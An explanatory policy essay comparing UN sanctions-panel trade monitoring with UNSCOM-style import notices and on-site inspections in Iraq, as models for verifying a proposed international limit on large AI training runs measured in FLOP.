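# Monitoring traded goods versus monitoring activities for AI training compliance

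## What sanctions panels monitor and what an AI training run is

An AI training run is the computation that produces or changes an AI model. Some researchers have proposed that states agree to limit or ban the largest runs, and any such agreement would need a way to check that its members comply. No international ban on training runs is in force, so the question is how to design a possible agreement.

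The United Nations has decades of practice in goods monitoring. Its sanctions panels use trade records to follow items, payments and the parties to a sale. Enforcing a limit on AI training also requires activity monitoring, which means establishing what people do with equipment after it is installed. The chips used for a forbidden training run may have arrived lawfully, with all their paperwork in order. It is an open question how much goods monitoring can reveal about the way chips are used, and what else an international monitor would need.

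### Sanctions committees and their experts

The UN Security Council can require every member state to stop selling certain goods to a country, or to freeze the assets of listed people and companies. It creates a committee of all fifteen Council members for each set of sanctions. Diplomats in New York could not easily see whether anyone was complying, so in the 1990s the Council began appointing outside experts to check. *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees* (Kapoor, 2024) lists 14 sanctions regimes as of June 2024, with nine expert bodies serving ten of them. Most of these bodies are called a "panel of experts" or "group of experts".

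Panel members are consultants on short contracts, not UN staff. They gather information, investigate suspected breaches and write reports. They can also suggest names for the sanctions list, but the committee or the Council decides. Much of a panel's influence comes from publicity. The panel on Angola, whose March 2000 report became something of a template, named private companies and sitting heads of state.

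The panel on North Korea, which worked from 2009 to 2024, is the closest precedent because it dealt with both a weapons programme and the purchases that fed it. At least half of the specialities that the United Nations lists for the panel's members concern how goods get from a seller to a buyer: customs, export controls, procurement, finance, and air and maritime transport. The rest are nuclear issues, missiles and other weapons.

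In one case, the UN Panel of Experts (2020) traced two armoured Mercedes limousines, luxury goods that nobody may sell to North Korea. The cars left the German factory for an Italian armouring firm in February 2018, and their owner registered them in Italy. In June, a different Italian company shipped cars with the same vehicle identification numbers from Rotterdam to a firm in Dalian, China. The Dalian port authorities did not approve the plan for moving them on, the consignee on the papers changed twice, and the cars went to Osaka and then to Busan in South Korea. There they were loaded onto a Togo-flagged ship, which sailed on 1 October with a Russian port as its stated destination. Soon afterwards the ship stopped transmitting its position. It resumed on 19 October near its last reported position, and Russia had no record of the ship in any of its Far Eastern ports in between.

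This detection depended on a unique number on each car, a chain of companies that kept paperwork, and people willing to share it. The consignee in Osaka gave the panel documents, and Russia checked its port records. Payments can also provide evidence. In another case, the panel found that a human resources company had paid about $14,000 to a Belarusian vodka maker on behalf of a buyer in Hong Kong, an unusual payment for a company of that kind.

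Resale can make goods hard to trace. In November 2019, North Korean state media published photographs of three industrial robots in a fish-processing plant. The manufacturer, ABB, identified the model and concluded that its Shanghai factory had built them between April 2017 and November 2018. But the factory had made several hundred robots of that model, and ABB found no record of a delivery to North Korea. ABB also usually plays no part in the large second-hand market for robots.

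A panel cannot compel anyone to answer, so it relies on public information and what states and firms choose to hand over. According to Kapoor, the North Korea panel reported in 2016 that about 40% of its requests to member states had gone unanswered.

States also control whether a panel exists. Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto the renewal of a panel's mandate. Russia vetoed the renewal for the North Korea panel in March 2024, and the mandate expired on 30 April. Eleven states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, now run a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its report *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) draws on evidence from those governments and from open sources. The team therefore relies on the same kinds of sources as the UN panel did, but it can't claim to speak for all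 states as the UN does.

On 17 September 2026, vetoes by Russia and China also blocked renewal of the Iran panel. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) records eleven votes for renewal, two abstentions and the two vetoes; Russia argued that the legal basis for the sanctions had lapsed in October 2025. The loss was partly formal, because a week earlier The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) had reported that the committee had no chair and that nobody had reconstituted the panel since the sanctions returned the year before. An AI agreement placed under this type of body would face the same risk of a veto, especially as the states with the most AI chips include permanent members of the Council.

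A case from the UN Panel of Experts (2013) suggests that monitoring may fall short even when every state cooperates and every document turns up. A Chinese company had sold North Korea six heavy off-road trucks. China gave the panel the end-user certificate, a document in which the buyer declares what the goods are for. It included the contract number and truck model, and in it a trading company of the North Korean forestry ministry certified that the trucks were for carrying timber. Trucks carrying missiles then appeared in a military parade. UN image analysts compared pictures of the parade with the manufacturer's advertisements and found that the cabs, fenders, exhausts, fuel tanks and tires matched exactly. The panel judged it most likely that North Korea had broken its promise and converted the trucks into missile launchers. It also noted that the sanctions resolutions did not prohibit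 exporting lumber transporters.

The documents correctly identified the seller, the buyer and the goods, but misstated how the goods would be used. The panel discovered this because North Korea drove the trucks past cameras. An operator who trains a forbidden model in a data centre has no reason to make the training public.

### What happens in a training run

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called model weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. At the start of training the weights are useless. The software feeds in a batch of text, the model predicts what comes next, and the software measures how far off the predictions are. It then works out which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. After many repetitions the predictions become good. Developers usually follow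 this with further rounds of training, which adjust the same weights using narrower material or rewards for solving problems.

Training produces a set of files holding the final weights. Using those files to run the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, is called inference. Inference involves much the same arithmetic as the prediction step in training, but it doesn't change the weights.

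The same chips can be used for both training and inference. An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built to do huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. A data centre is a building that houses racks of servers containing these chips, along with their power supply, cooling and network. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips at once, and they have to exchange results continually because they are all working on the same set of weights. A company can switch a hall full of chips from inference to training from one day to the next by changing the software, without moving goods across a border or making a payment.

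Training and inference also overlap more than their definitions suggest. When developers train a model by rewarding good solutions, the model first has to produce those solutions, which is inference. A large part of such a training run can therefore be inference, with weight updates in between.

### Measuring the size of a run

The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it. One operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, is a FLOP (short for "floating-point operation"). The total follows from four quantities:

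**total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time**

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second if nothing ever held it up. For an H100 it is roughly 10^15, a million billion, in the 16-bit number format common in training, and about twice that in a coarser 8-bit format. Real runs fall well short of the peak, because chips wait for data and for one another; 40% is a reasonable figure for a well-run job. Take 1,000 H100s at 40% for 30 days, which is about 2.6 million seconds:

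1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10^24 FLOP

Because the formula multiplies its terms, a developer can offset a decrease in one by increasing another. A hundred chips, for example, would reach the same total in 300 days. A good sales record can supply the number of chips and their peak speed, but the share of peak achieved and the time spent on one job depend on what the operator does after delivery. The total is zero if the operator leaves the chips idle.

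### Compute thresholds in law and in proposals

Lawmakers have started to regulate training runs based on this total. A compute threshold is an amount of FLOP above which a training run becomes reportable, restricted or forbidden, and two are now in law. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Since August 2025, its developer has had to notify the European Commission and meet extra requirements for testing, security and incident reporting. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish information about their safety practices and report serious incidents to the state. Neither law forbids a training run, whatever its size, and both rely on the developer's own count of the compute used.

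The proposals for a ban set much lower thresholds. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards AI much smarter than humans as a likely cause of human extinction. Their treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The last column of the table applies the formula above, again assuming H100s at 40% of peak.

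| Threshold | Status | Consequence | H100s needed to reach it in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Proposed by Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring | About 10 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Proposed by Scher and colleagues | Prohibition | About 1,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, in force | Notice to the Commission, extra safety duties | About 10,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | California SB 53, in force | Published safety information, incident reports | About 100,000 |

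The proposed treaty would ban new training runs as large as those that produced some existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. They deliberately set the threshold low because nobody knows how much computation it takes to reach a dangerous level of ability, and because better algorithms and data keep raising what a developer can get out of a given amount. Those improvements also create the main weakness of any fixed threshold, since a run just under it in five years could produce a far more capable model than the same run today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research on algorithms, which is even harder to detect from outside than a training run.

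The draft would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025), or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. By the formula, 16 H100s at 40% of peak would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, or perhaps half that in the 8-bit format. The limit would therefore help considerably to enforce the ban, but it would do little for the tier below, because the same chips would pass 10^22 FLOP in under three weeks. Inside the monitored facilities, inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference.

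None of this is close to adoption. Tens of thousands of people, many of them researchers, signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, but Scher and colleagues say the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist.

Researchers have nonetheless studied how to verify such an agreement, and have had to address the difference between monitoring goods and monitoring activities. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, treat an unauthorised data centre and an unauthorised training run as separate violations. Two of their ten methods resemble a sanctions panel's work: searching customs data for a surge in chip imports far beyond what a region's declared facilities need, and having banks flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware. Both are ways to find undeclared data centres. Neither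 would detect an unauthorised run in a declared data centre whose chips match the declared number, because the run would add nothing to customs or bank records.

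## Why a record of chip purchases does not show a training run

A rule about goods limits who may hold an item, while a rule about an activity limits what people may do, whatever equipment they use. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has both. Articles V and VI cover goods. They contain the 16-chip limit and forbid anyone to sell or transfer AI chips without authorisation from the treaty's technical body. Article IV covers an activity, banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Article VII gives inspectors tools for checking what the chips are doing, including cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work. Inspectors would not need these tools if a register of chips already showed how the chips were being used.

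An operator can break the goods rule without breaking the activity rule, or the reverse. If a company hides 500 H100s in a warehouse and never plugs them in, it breaks only the goods rule, so an inspector who finds the chips has no proof of a training run. A forbidden run on registered chips breaks only the activity rule.

The more uses an item has, the less a record of its purchase reveals about what the buyer is doing with it. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that the harder it is to distinguish military from civilian uses, the more monitoring an arms control agreement needs. A missile silo has few civilian uses, so finding one is mostly enough to establish its purpose. A large AI cluster is hard to miss, but *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products,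 intelligence analysis and military programmes. Daley expects that a monitor checking a compute threshold might ask for much more than an inventory: how the chips are connected, how busy they are, what passes over the network, and details of the training job itself.

US export controls already face this problem. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe ten ways to check on exported chips. Six establish where the chips are, two establish who the buyer is, and only two concern how the chips are used. One of those two compares a customer's declared use with its line of business, so a biology laboratory that wanted an unusually large amount of computing power would attract questions. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check's effectiveness as low because a front company can declare a business that justifies the chips. The other is an audit of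 cloud providers, which measures only how much computing capacity they supply to their customers.

The United States does have a rule about training itself. Americans may need a licence to provide services for training a model if they know that the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for an entity based in a country under a US arms embargo. But the rule depends on the provider knowing the purpose, and a shipping document can at most repeat what the buyer declared. Ansari (2026) argues more generally in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls assume an ability to verify use after the sale but do not provide it.

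### The argument from trade to training

Anyone who wants to detect forbidden training from trade data needs an argument along these lines:

1. A prohibited run needs many specialised chips.
2. Those chips pass through a monitored sale.
3. The records of such sales are complete.
4. Holding more chips than lawful work requires indicates prohibited training.

The first three premises would be enough to find an undeclared data centre. Getting from there to a training run takes the fourth.

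Very few companies make advanced AI chips, so most chips begin with a sale that somebody could monitor. But Wasil and colleagues note that a state could evade customs analysis by making its own chips or using older ones, and a developer can also rent chips instead of buying them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million would fill 45 clusters of 100,000 chips each. A large unexplained surplus of chips is a fair reason for suspicion if someone knows how many chips the lawful work requires and can rule out stockpiling or resale.

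The premise that a prohibited run needs many chips looks the safest of the four, and it is correct for the largest runs today. An H100 at 40% of its 16-bit peak performs about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29 days on 100,000 chips and 290 days on 10,000. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, likewise says that training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run the finished model.

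However, the chips need not all be in one place. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider a run spread over 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each, and argue that a state determined to cheat would accept a 30% higher cost. Splitting the run this way makes each purchase less conspicuous but leaves the total number of chips about the same. Scher and Thiergart also warn that the meaning of "specialised" may shift, since developers might one day pool gaming processors for training. A more serious difficulty is that the total number of chips needed for a run is falling.

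### Better algorithms shrink the purchase

Improvements in algorithms and data weaken a fixed compute threshold, and they also reduce the number of chips a developer has to buy. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train this year might take a tenth of that next year, and its developer would then need a tenth of the chips.

Researchers disagree widely about the speed of this decline. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* has one of the lowest recent estimates, a factor of about 1.6 a year, which counts only improvements at a fixed model size and a fixed amount of data. Scher and Thiergart use a factor of about 3, from a 2024 study, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) is a factor of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. At the high end, MIRI's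 *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the requirement halving every two months. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the draft treaty comes from.)

The table applies these rates to an ability that today takes 100,000 chips 29 days to reach. It shows how many chips it would take to reach that ability in 29 days at later dates.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Chips after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
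|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6× | 62,500 | 39,000 | 24,000 |
| Scher and Thiergart | 3× | 33,000 | 11,000 | 3,700 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| MIRI | 60× | 1,700 | 28 | Fewer than 1 |

The last entry is hard to believe, which is a good reason not to extend the highest estimate over several years. A common way to make these estimates is to pick a level of ability, find the successive models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure the slope of the line through them. Often there are only a handful of such models, because companies rarely publish how much compute they used. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), careless use of this kind of method would have produced an estimated improvement of 5^12 times (about 244 million) in a year. Ho concedes that one of his papers may have overstated the rate by up to a factor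 of nine, because it assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time.

Comparisons of individual models show that reaching a given level of performance takes less training compute over time, but they show less clearly how fast that amount is falling. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, a model from 2020, yet does far better on a standard test of general knowledge. Epoch AI calculates from this comparison that the compute needed falls by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. According to an analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than the earlier GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into the later rounds of training on a smaller model.

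Small buyers may not catch up soon, because some algorithmic improvements help large runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. For runs of 10^15 FLOP, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same result. At 3 × 10^16 FLOP the advantage was 26 times, and extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP, with later improvements included, gives more than 20,000 times. On this view, much of the measured progress came from growing compute budgets, which let developers get more out of a few good ideas, and someone with a hundred chips would gain far less from the same ideas.

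This offers only limited support for trade monitoring, because the same work implies that the chip purchase needed for a run of 10^23 FLOP still shrinks by a factor of about 2.2 a year, to about a fifth after two years. The experiments also stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the result for large runs is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, also reduces the compute needed for a given capability. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the compute. But somebody must already have trained the larger model, so distillation would help a latecomer copy an existing dangerous ability more than it would help a developer trying to reach one first. A ban that came early enough would therefore slow this part of the decline in compute requirements.

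Barnett argues that as the computing power needed to train a dangerous model falls, governments enforcing a treaty would have to keep lowering the threshold for monitored facilities, and eventually clusters too small for anyone to monitor would be enough. Both changes would make trade data less informative, because a purchase of 1,000 chips stands out much less than one of 100,000. Large buyers would still tend to have the most capable models at any given time, since they can use the better algorithms too. Watching the largest purchases could therefore keep a government informed of the most advanced projects, but it would not be enough to enforce a ban meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger.

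Developers can also raise a finished model's abilities by letting it compute for longer on each problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats this as a separate loophole in training thresholds, because it requires no additional training compute. A buyer might need many chips for this purpose and never start a prohibited training run.

### One purchase file, several possible uses

If premises 1 to 3 hold perfectly for the 100,000 chips in the earlier example, the run is above the threshold, the chips came through a monitored sale, and the records are complete. Over a year, the chips supply 36.5 million chip-days, and the 10^26 run uses 2.9 million of them, or 8%.

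The owner could spend the whole year serving a chatbot. It could serve the chatbot for eleven months and train the forbidden model in the twelfth. Or it could keep 92,000 chips on the chatbot all year and use the other 8,000 to train the model slowly, and customers might never notice a change in service. The purchase record would be identical in all three cases, with the same seller, quantity, price, delivery address and serial numbers.

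Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the difficulty precise:

**odds after seeing the file = odds before × (probability of the file if the buyer trains ÷ probability of the file if the buyer only runs a chatbot)**

Suppose an investigator believes that one in every 100 companies with a cluster of this size would break the ban. If both kinds of company would buy the same chips in the same way, the ratio in brackets is 1, and the investigator's estimate stays at one in 100 after reading the file. The estimate should rise only if the file contains something that a chatbot business would be less likely to buy than a violator.

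### What purchase records can rule out

Trade data are more useful for ruling out a prohibited training run than for proving one. If the records are complete, they show how many chips a buyer has, which limits how much training the buyer could have done.

To be safe, the limit has to assume a more efficient operator than any real one. Scher and colleagues count every operation in full even when it uses a coarser number format, so the limit uses the H100's 8-bit peak of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second. At 100% of that speed, one chip could perform about 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so a run of 10^26 FLOP within a year needs at least 1,600 H100s. A university that owns 1,000 and has no access to others cannot have done such a run, and no inspection is needed to establish that. With the more realistic assumption of 40% of the 16-bit peak, the minimum rises to about 8,000. A buyer with 5,000 chips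 is therefore unlikely to have done the run, but it remains possible.

The same calculation clears far fewer buyers when the threshold is low. At full 8-bit speed, 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year, so the university with 1,000 chips would have enough to violate the draft treaty. Falling compute requirements put pressure on governments to lower their thresholds, and each reduction means trade records can clear fewer buyers.

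The limit also depends on how long the chips run. At full 8-bit speed, the university's 1,000 chips could complete a 10^26 run in about 19 months, so a purchase that looked harmless in its first year might not stay harmless. The count also has to include any older chips, second-hand chips and rented capacity the buyer could use, and the chips of any partner willing to share a run, because leaving out one shipment can make a possible run look impossible.

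For a buyer with 100,000 chips, the limit is far above any of these thresholds. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the operator could keep a register of what its chips did, let inspectors verify it, and show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. In the example above, even at 40% of the 16-bit peak, inspectors would have to account for more than 92% of the year's chip-days to exclude a single run of 10^26 FLOP. The purchase file supplies the total of 36.5 million chip-days, but the operator or the inspectors have to supply the record of how they were used.

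## Import notices combined with inspections in Iraq in the 1990s

In the 1990s, the United Nations required Iraq and its suppliers' governments to report Iraq's imports of dual-use items, which have both permitted and prohibited uses. Inspectors in Iraq then checked where the items went and how Iraq used them. In the record of the UN Security Council's *3644th Meeting* (1996), Tono Eitel, the German ambassador who chaired the sanctions committee on Iraq, said the aim was to prevent Iraq from misusing lawful imports to make banned weapons. Lawfully bought AI chips could similarly be misused for prohibited training.

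### How the Council built the system

In early 1991 a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. In April, the UN Security Council's resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and the factories that made them. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it held. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to inspect sites and supervise the destruction, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with Iraq's nuclear programme. In August, resolution 707 required Iraq to give the inspectors a full disclosure of its past weapons programmes. In October, the Council approved plans in resolution 715 to monitor Iraq indefinitely so that it could not rebuild those programmes. Iraq accepted the plans only in November 1993.

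Resolution 715 also called for a way to monitor other countries' sales to Iraq, which took more than four years to work out. UNSCOM and the IAEA sent the sanctions committee a proposal in May 1994, but its members wanted a more exact list of the items that governments would have to report, and experts held two more seminars on it. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 7 December 1995 from the Chairman* (1995) contains the finished rules, which the Council approved unanimously on 27 March 1996 in resolution 1051 (1996).

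The import rules were mainly for the period after the general trade embargo on Iraq, which was still in force. But some dual-use items were already entering the country under humanitarian exemptions, so UNSCOM wanted the rules to start at once. Iraq had 60 days to begin following them. The UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1996) records that other states began on 1 October 1996, after only one government had said it was not ready.

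### One purchase, from notice to inspection

Suppose that an Iraqi vaccine plant in 1997 wanted to buy a fermenter, a vessel for growing microbes in bulk, from a European company. A fermenter can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons. Under the mechanism, the purchase would go through these steps:

1. Iraq fills in a notification form as early in the deal as possible and gives it to the UN monitoring centre in Baghdad, which forwards it to New York.
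2. In New York, a joint unit of UNSCOM and the IAEA gives the transaction a unique number. Iraq passes the number to the seller, so that everyone's papers refer to the same deal even if they describe the fermenter differently.
3. Before shipment, the seller's government sends the joint unit its own form, naming the supplier, the item, the end user or consignee, and the expected shipping date.
4. Customs experts process the two notices, and weapons specialists assess what the fermenter could do.
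5. The fermenter travels from the border to the plant with copies of its contract and shipping papers. Inspectors can check it on arrival, tag it and add it to the UN's file on the plant.
6. Inspectors visit the plant to confirm that the fermenter is there, and they come back later. Iraq has to give 30 days' notice before moving it.

Iraq and the supplier's government each had to file a notice, so Iraq could not hide an import just by withholding its own. The supplier's government would also have to withhold its notice or not know that the item was going to Iraq. A seller could hide the destination from that government by shipping through another country, so the rules required any transit country that learned the true destination to tell the joint unit.

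Two matching notices could still name the wrong user. Before the 1991 war, Iraq had bought dual-use goods through civilian bodies. The state oil-refining organisation, for example, handled contracts for the chemical weapons programme (UN Security Council, 2005). Iraq had also falsified an end-user certificate for a fermenter, naming a site other than the one where it planned to install the equipment. A supplier's government could repeat such false information in good faith, and only a visit to the named site would show that the fermenter was not there.

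The workload was manageable. UNSCOM expected no more than 2,000 shipments of dual-use goods in a normal year, or fewer than six a day.

### A duty to inform

The mechanism relied on notification rather than licensing. While the embargo lasted, the sanctions committee still decided whether Iraq could buy an item, and a few especially sensitive items needed UNSCOM's consent. Once the embargo ended, Iraq and its suppliers would have to report ordinary dual-use sales but would not need the joint unit's permission for them.

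If Iraq seemed to be importing more of an item than its lawful industry needed, UNSCOM and the IAEA would first ask it to stop ordering the item. The joint unit would then recommend that all states make no new commitments to supply the item, and if necessary the inspectors would discuss existing contracts with the suppliers' governments. Russia worried that UNSCOM might object to one country's sales while letting another's continue, and asked that any supplier facing an objection receive figures on what other countries had sold.

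The rules were stricter about unreported imports. If inspectors found an item in Iraq that someone should have reported but nobody had, the import itself was a breach. Inspectors would presume that Iraq had bought the item for a prohibited purpose, and the item could be destroyed. They could therefore establish a violation without working out what anyone had done with the item.

A reporting duty can also make trade records better evidence. An honest buyer has little reason to skip a form that normally can't lead to a refusal, but a dishonest one may want to hide the item, so a missing form should make investigators more suspicious.

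Undeclared dual-use equipment does not prove a prohibited activity. In late 1998, inspectors found dual-use equipment that Iraq had not declared, including filter presses, biological safety cabinets and a control unit for a fermenter. According to the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1999), inspections of undeclared sites in the same months found some of this equipment but no prohibited activity.

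### Monitoring inside Iraq

UNSCOM began monitoring sites well before the import notices started. Its April 1995 progress report, the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), describes how the monitoring worked.

Monitoring first required a baseline, a verified inventory of sites and equipment. An inspector who finds a fermenter in a factory can't tell whether it is new without knowing what was there before. Iraq had to declare its dual-use equipment and update the declaration every six months. UNSCOM's teams checked the declarations on site, listed and tagged the important equipment, and wrote a file for each site on what to monitor and how. Inspectors based in Baghdad then visited the sites regularly, often without notice.

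| Area | Baseline work | Cameras | Visits by Baghdad-based teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 32 baseline inspections | 41 at 15 sites | 178 in about six months |
| Chemical | 57 sites in 1994 | 30 at 6 sites | 70 since October 1994 |
| Biological | About 80 sites to monitor | 24 at 5 sites | 51, to 20 sites, during an interim phase |

UNSCOM also installed 15 automatic air samplers at eight chemical sites, and its staff in Baghdad could watch live video from 107 remote-controlled cameras. By April 1995, an American U-2 spy plane had flown 243 missions for UNSCOM, and a Baghdad-based aerial team had flown another 550, to watch known sites and look for new ones.

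Some of these tools were closer to goods monitoring and others to activity monitoring. A tag identifies an item and helps inspectors notice when it moves. A camera can show how people use a machine, and an air sampler can pick up traces of what a chemical plant is making. Iraq was allowed to keep shorter-range missiles, so inspectors watched its test flights. They also examined a random 10% of its operational missiles three times a year for changes that would extend their range.

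In 1996, when UNSCOM was about to destroy Al Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons factory, it agreed to spare three industrial chillers because Iraq wanted them for hospitals. Inspectors tagged the chillers. Iraq then moved one without the required notice and said it would go on the production lines of an industrial plant, so UNSCOM placed a camera on it. An import notice would not have revealed the new purpose, because the chiller was already in Iraq, and the tag could not show what the chiller was cooling.

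Monitoring could fail if UNSCOM watched the wrong places. In 1993, it decided it could track Iraq's Volga anti-aircraft missiles by watching the main sites that maintained them. Iraq was secretly adapting the missiles to hit ground targets more than 100 kilometres away, and admitted this only after August 1995. UNSCOM then set out to tag every Volga missile, and by October 1996 it had tagged nearly 90% of those Iraq had identified.

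Cameras also could not show what had happened before they were installed. Sixteen of the 24 biological cameras were at Al Hakam, which Iraq claimed had always been an animal-feed plant. They could record the plant's activities in 1995, but not the biological weapons production that had taken place there before 1991. UNSCOM uncovered that production through other evidence, including unexplained imports of growth media, the nutrients used to grow bacteria. An AI monitor that installed its equipment after a training run had finished would likewise need older records to find the run.

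### Dividing the work between trade and sites

Two principles in the April 1995 report are useful for designing an AI monitor. The first is that UNSCOM needed several methods, because "no one of these elements on its own would suffice to provide confidence". The cases above suggest why. A notice could name a false destination, a tag could stay on a machine whose use had changed, and a camera covered only the place where it was installed. By comparing sources, inspectors might catch a deception that had worked against one of them.

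Under the second principle, trade monitoring was to concentrate on what Iraq would have to import to restart a banned programme, and inspections on technologies it had already mastered. For example, Iraqi workshops could build some of the equipment for a chemical weapons plant, but they needed imported corrosion-resistant alloys. Customs officers would look for the alloys, and inspectors would visit the workshops.

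The right division of work between import monitoring and inspections changes as a country's industry develops. In the early 1980s, Iraq imported all the precursors for its chemical weapons, the chemicals used to make the finished agents. It later learned to make many of them itself, or came close. Each time it succeeded, import records became less useful and inspections had to cover more.

The same would happen with a state that makes its own AI chips. If a state imports all its chips, monitors can use a complete set of notices to count how many have arrived. If it has its own chip factory, the notices might cover only the machines and materials that the factory still buys abroad. Monitors could use these to estimate roughly how many chips the factory could make, but it could keep running for years on machines it already had. At 10,000 chips a month, it would make enough for a 100,000-chip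 cluster in ten months, with no chip imports. If the state also made the machines and materials, trade monitors would have very little to track.

UNSCOM's principle would then require inspectors to monitor the chip factory as well as the data centres. For the missiles that Iraq was allowed to build, UNSCOM put cameras on key production equipment and tagged the missiles as the factories finished them. A body monitoring AI training could likewise register chips at the factory.

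The division also depends on knowing what the state can make, and UNSCOM was sometimes unsure. Iraq said it had never experimented with UDMH, a fuel that improves the performance of liquid-fuelled rockets, but UNSCOM had information to the contrary. If Iraq had mastered engines that used the fuel, UNSCOM would have had to change its missile monitoring. A state that understated the output or quality of its chip factories could similarly mislead a body monitoring AI training.

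### Obstruction, withdrawal and return

Iraq's cooperation was uneven. In June 1996, it kept an UNSCOM search team out of several sites, claiming they concerned national security, and the Council demanded immediate access in another unanimous resolution. Within a short period that year, tags disappeared from two pieces of dual-use equipment.

The system broke down in 1998. On 5 August, Iraq ended UNSCOM's search for remaining weapons, and on 31 October it also stopped the monitoring teams. UNSCOM's staff left on 11 November and returned six days later, after Iraq had promised to cooperate. On 10 December, Iraqi officials kept an inspection team waiting outside a site for 45 minutes, and the inspectors found that someone had deliberately emptied it. UNSCOM withdrew all its staff on 16 December, and the United States and Britain began military action the same day.

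The withdrawal also damaged goods monitoring. Iraq filed no more import notices after 15 December. Supplier governments were still required to file theirs, but UNSCOM had nobody in Iraq to check the deliveries. If a supplier's notice reported a fermenter shipped to a vaccine plant, UNSCOM could no longer confirm that it had arrived.

The Council asked a panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim how to restore the inspections. The panel reported that inspectors had eliminated the bulk of Iraq's banned programmes, but that important questions remained and UNSCOM had never used its monitoring plan to its full potential (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999*). It considered import notices a critical part of any future system, but wanted the 1995 list of dual-use items updated. It also accepted that complete verification might be impossible, because inspectors can never be fully certain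 that a whole country contains no easily hidden items.

In December 1999, the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), but inspections did not resume until 27 November 2002. Cortright, Millar and colleagues (2003), in *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq*, counted more than 350 inspections by UNMOVIC and the IAEA in the first two months. The inspectors had unrestricted access in that time and found no weapons of mass destruction. UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites when it stopped inspecting on 18 March 2003, just before the US-led invasion.

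### How well the monitoring worked

UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* gives a favourable account of the monitoring. It reports that Iraq hid some banned missile projects in 1992 and 1993 but halted them once the monitoring system was fully running, and resumed banned missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. UNMOVIC also concluded that Iraq had stopped making chemical weapons in 1991. It said the import notices let inspectors check the end user of new dual-use imports, and in a report published by the UN Security Council (2006) it said it was highly confident that Iraq had not diverted these items to banned activities.

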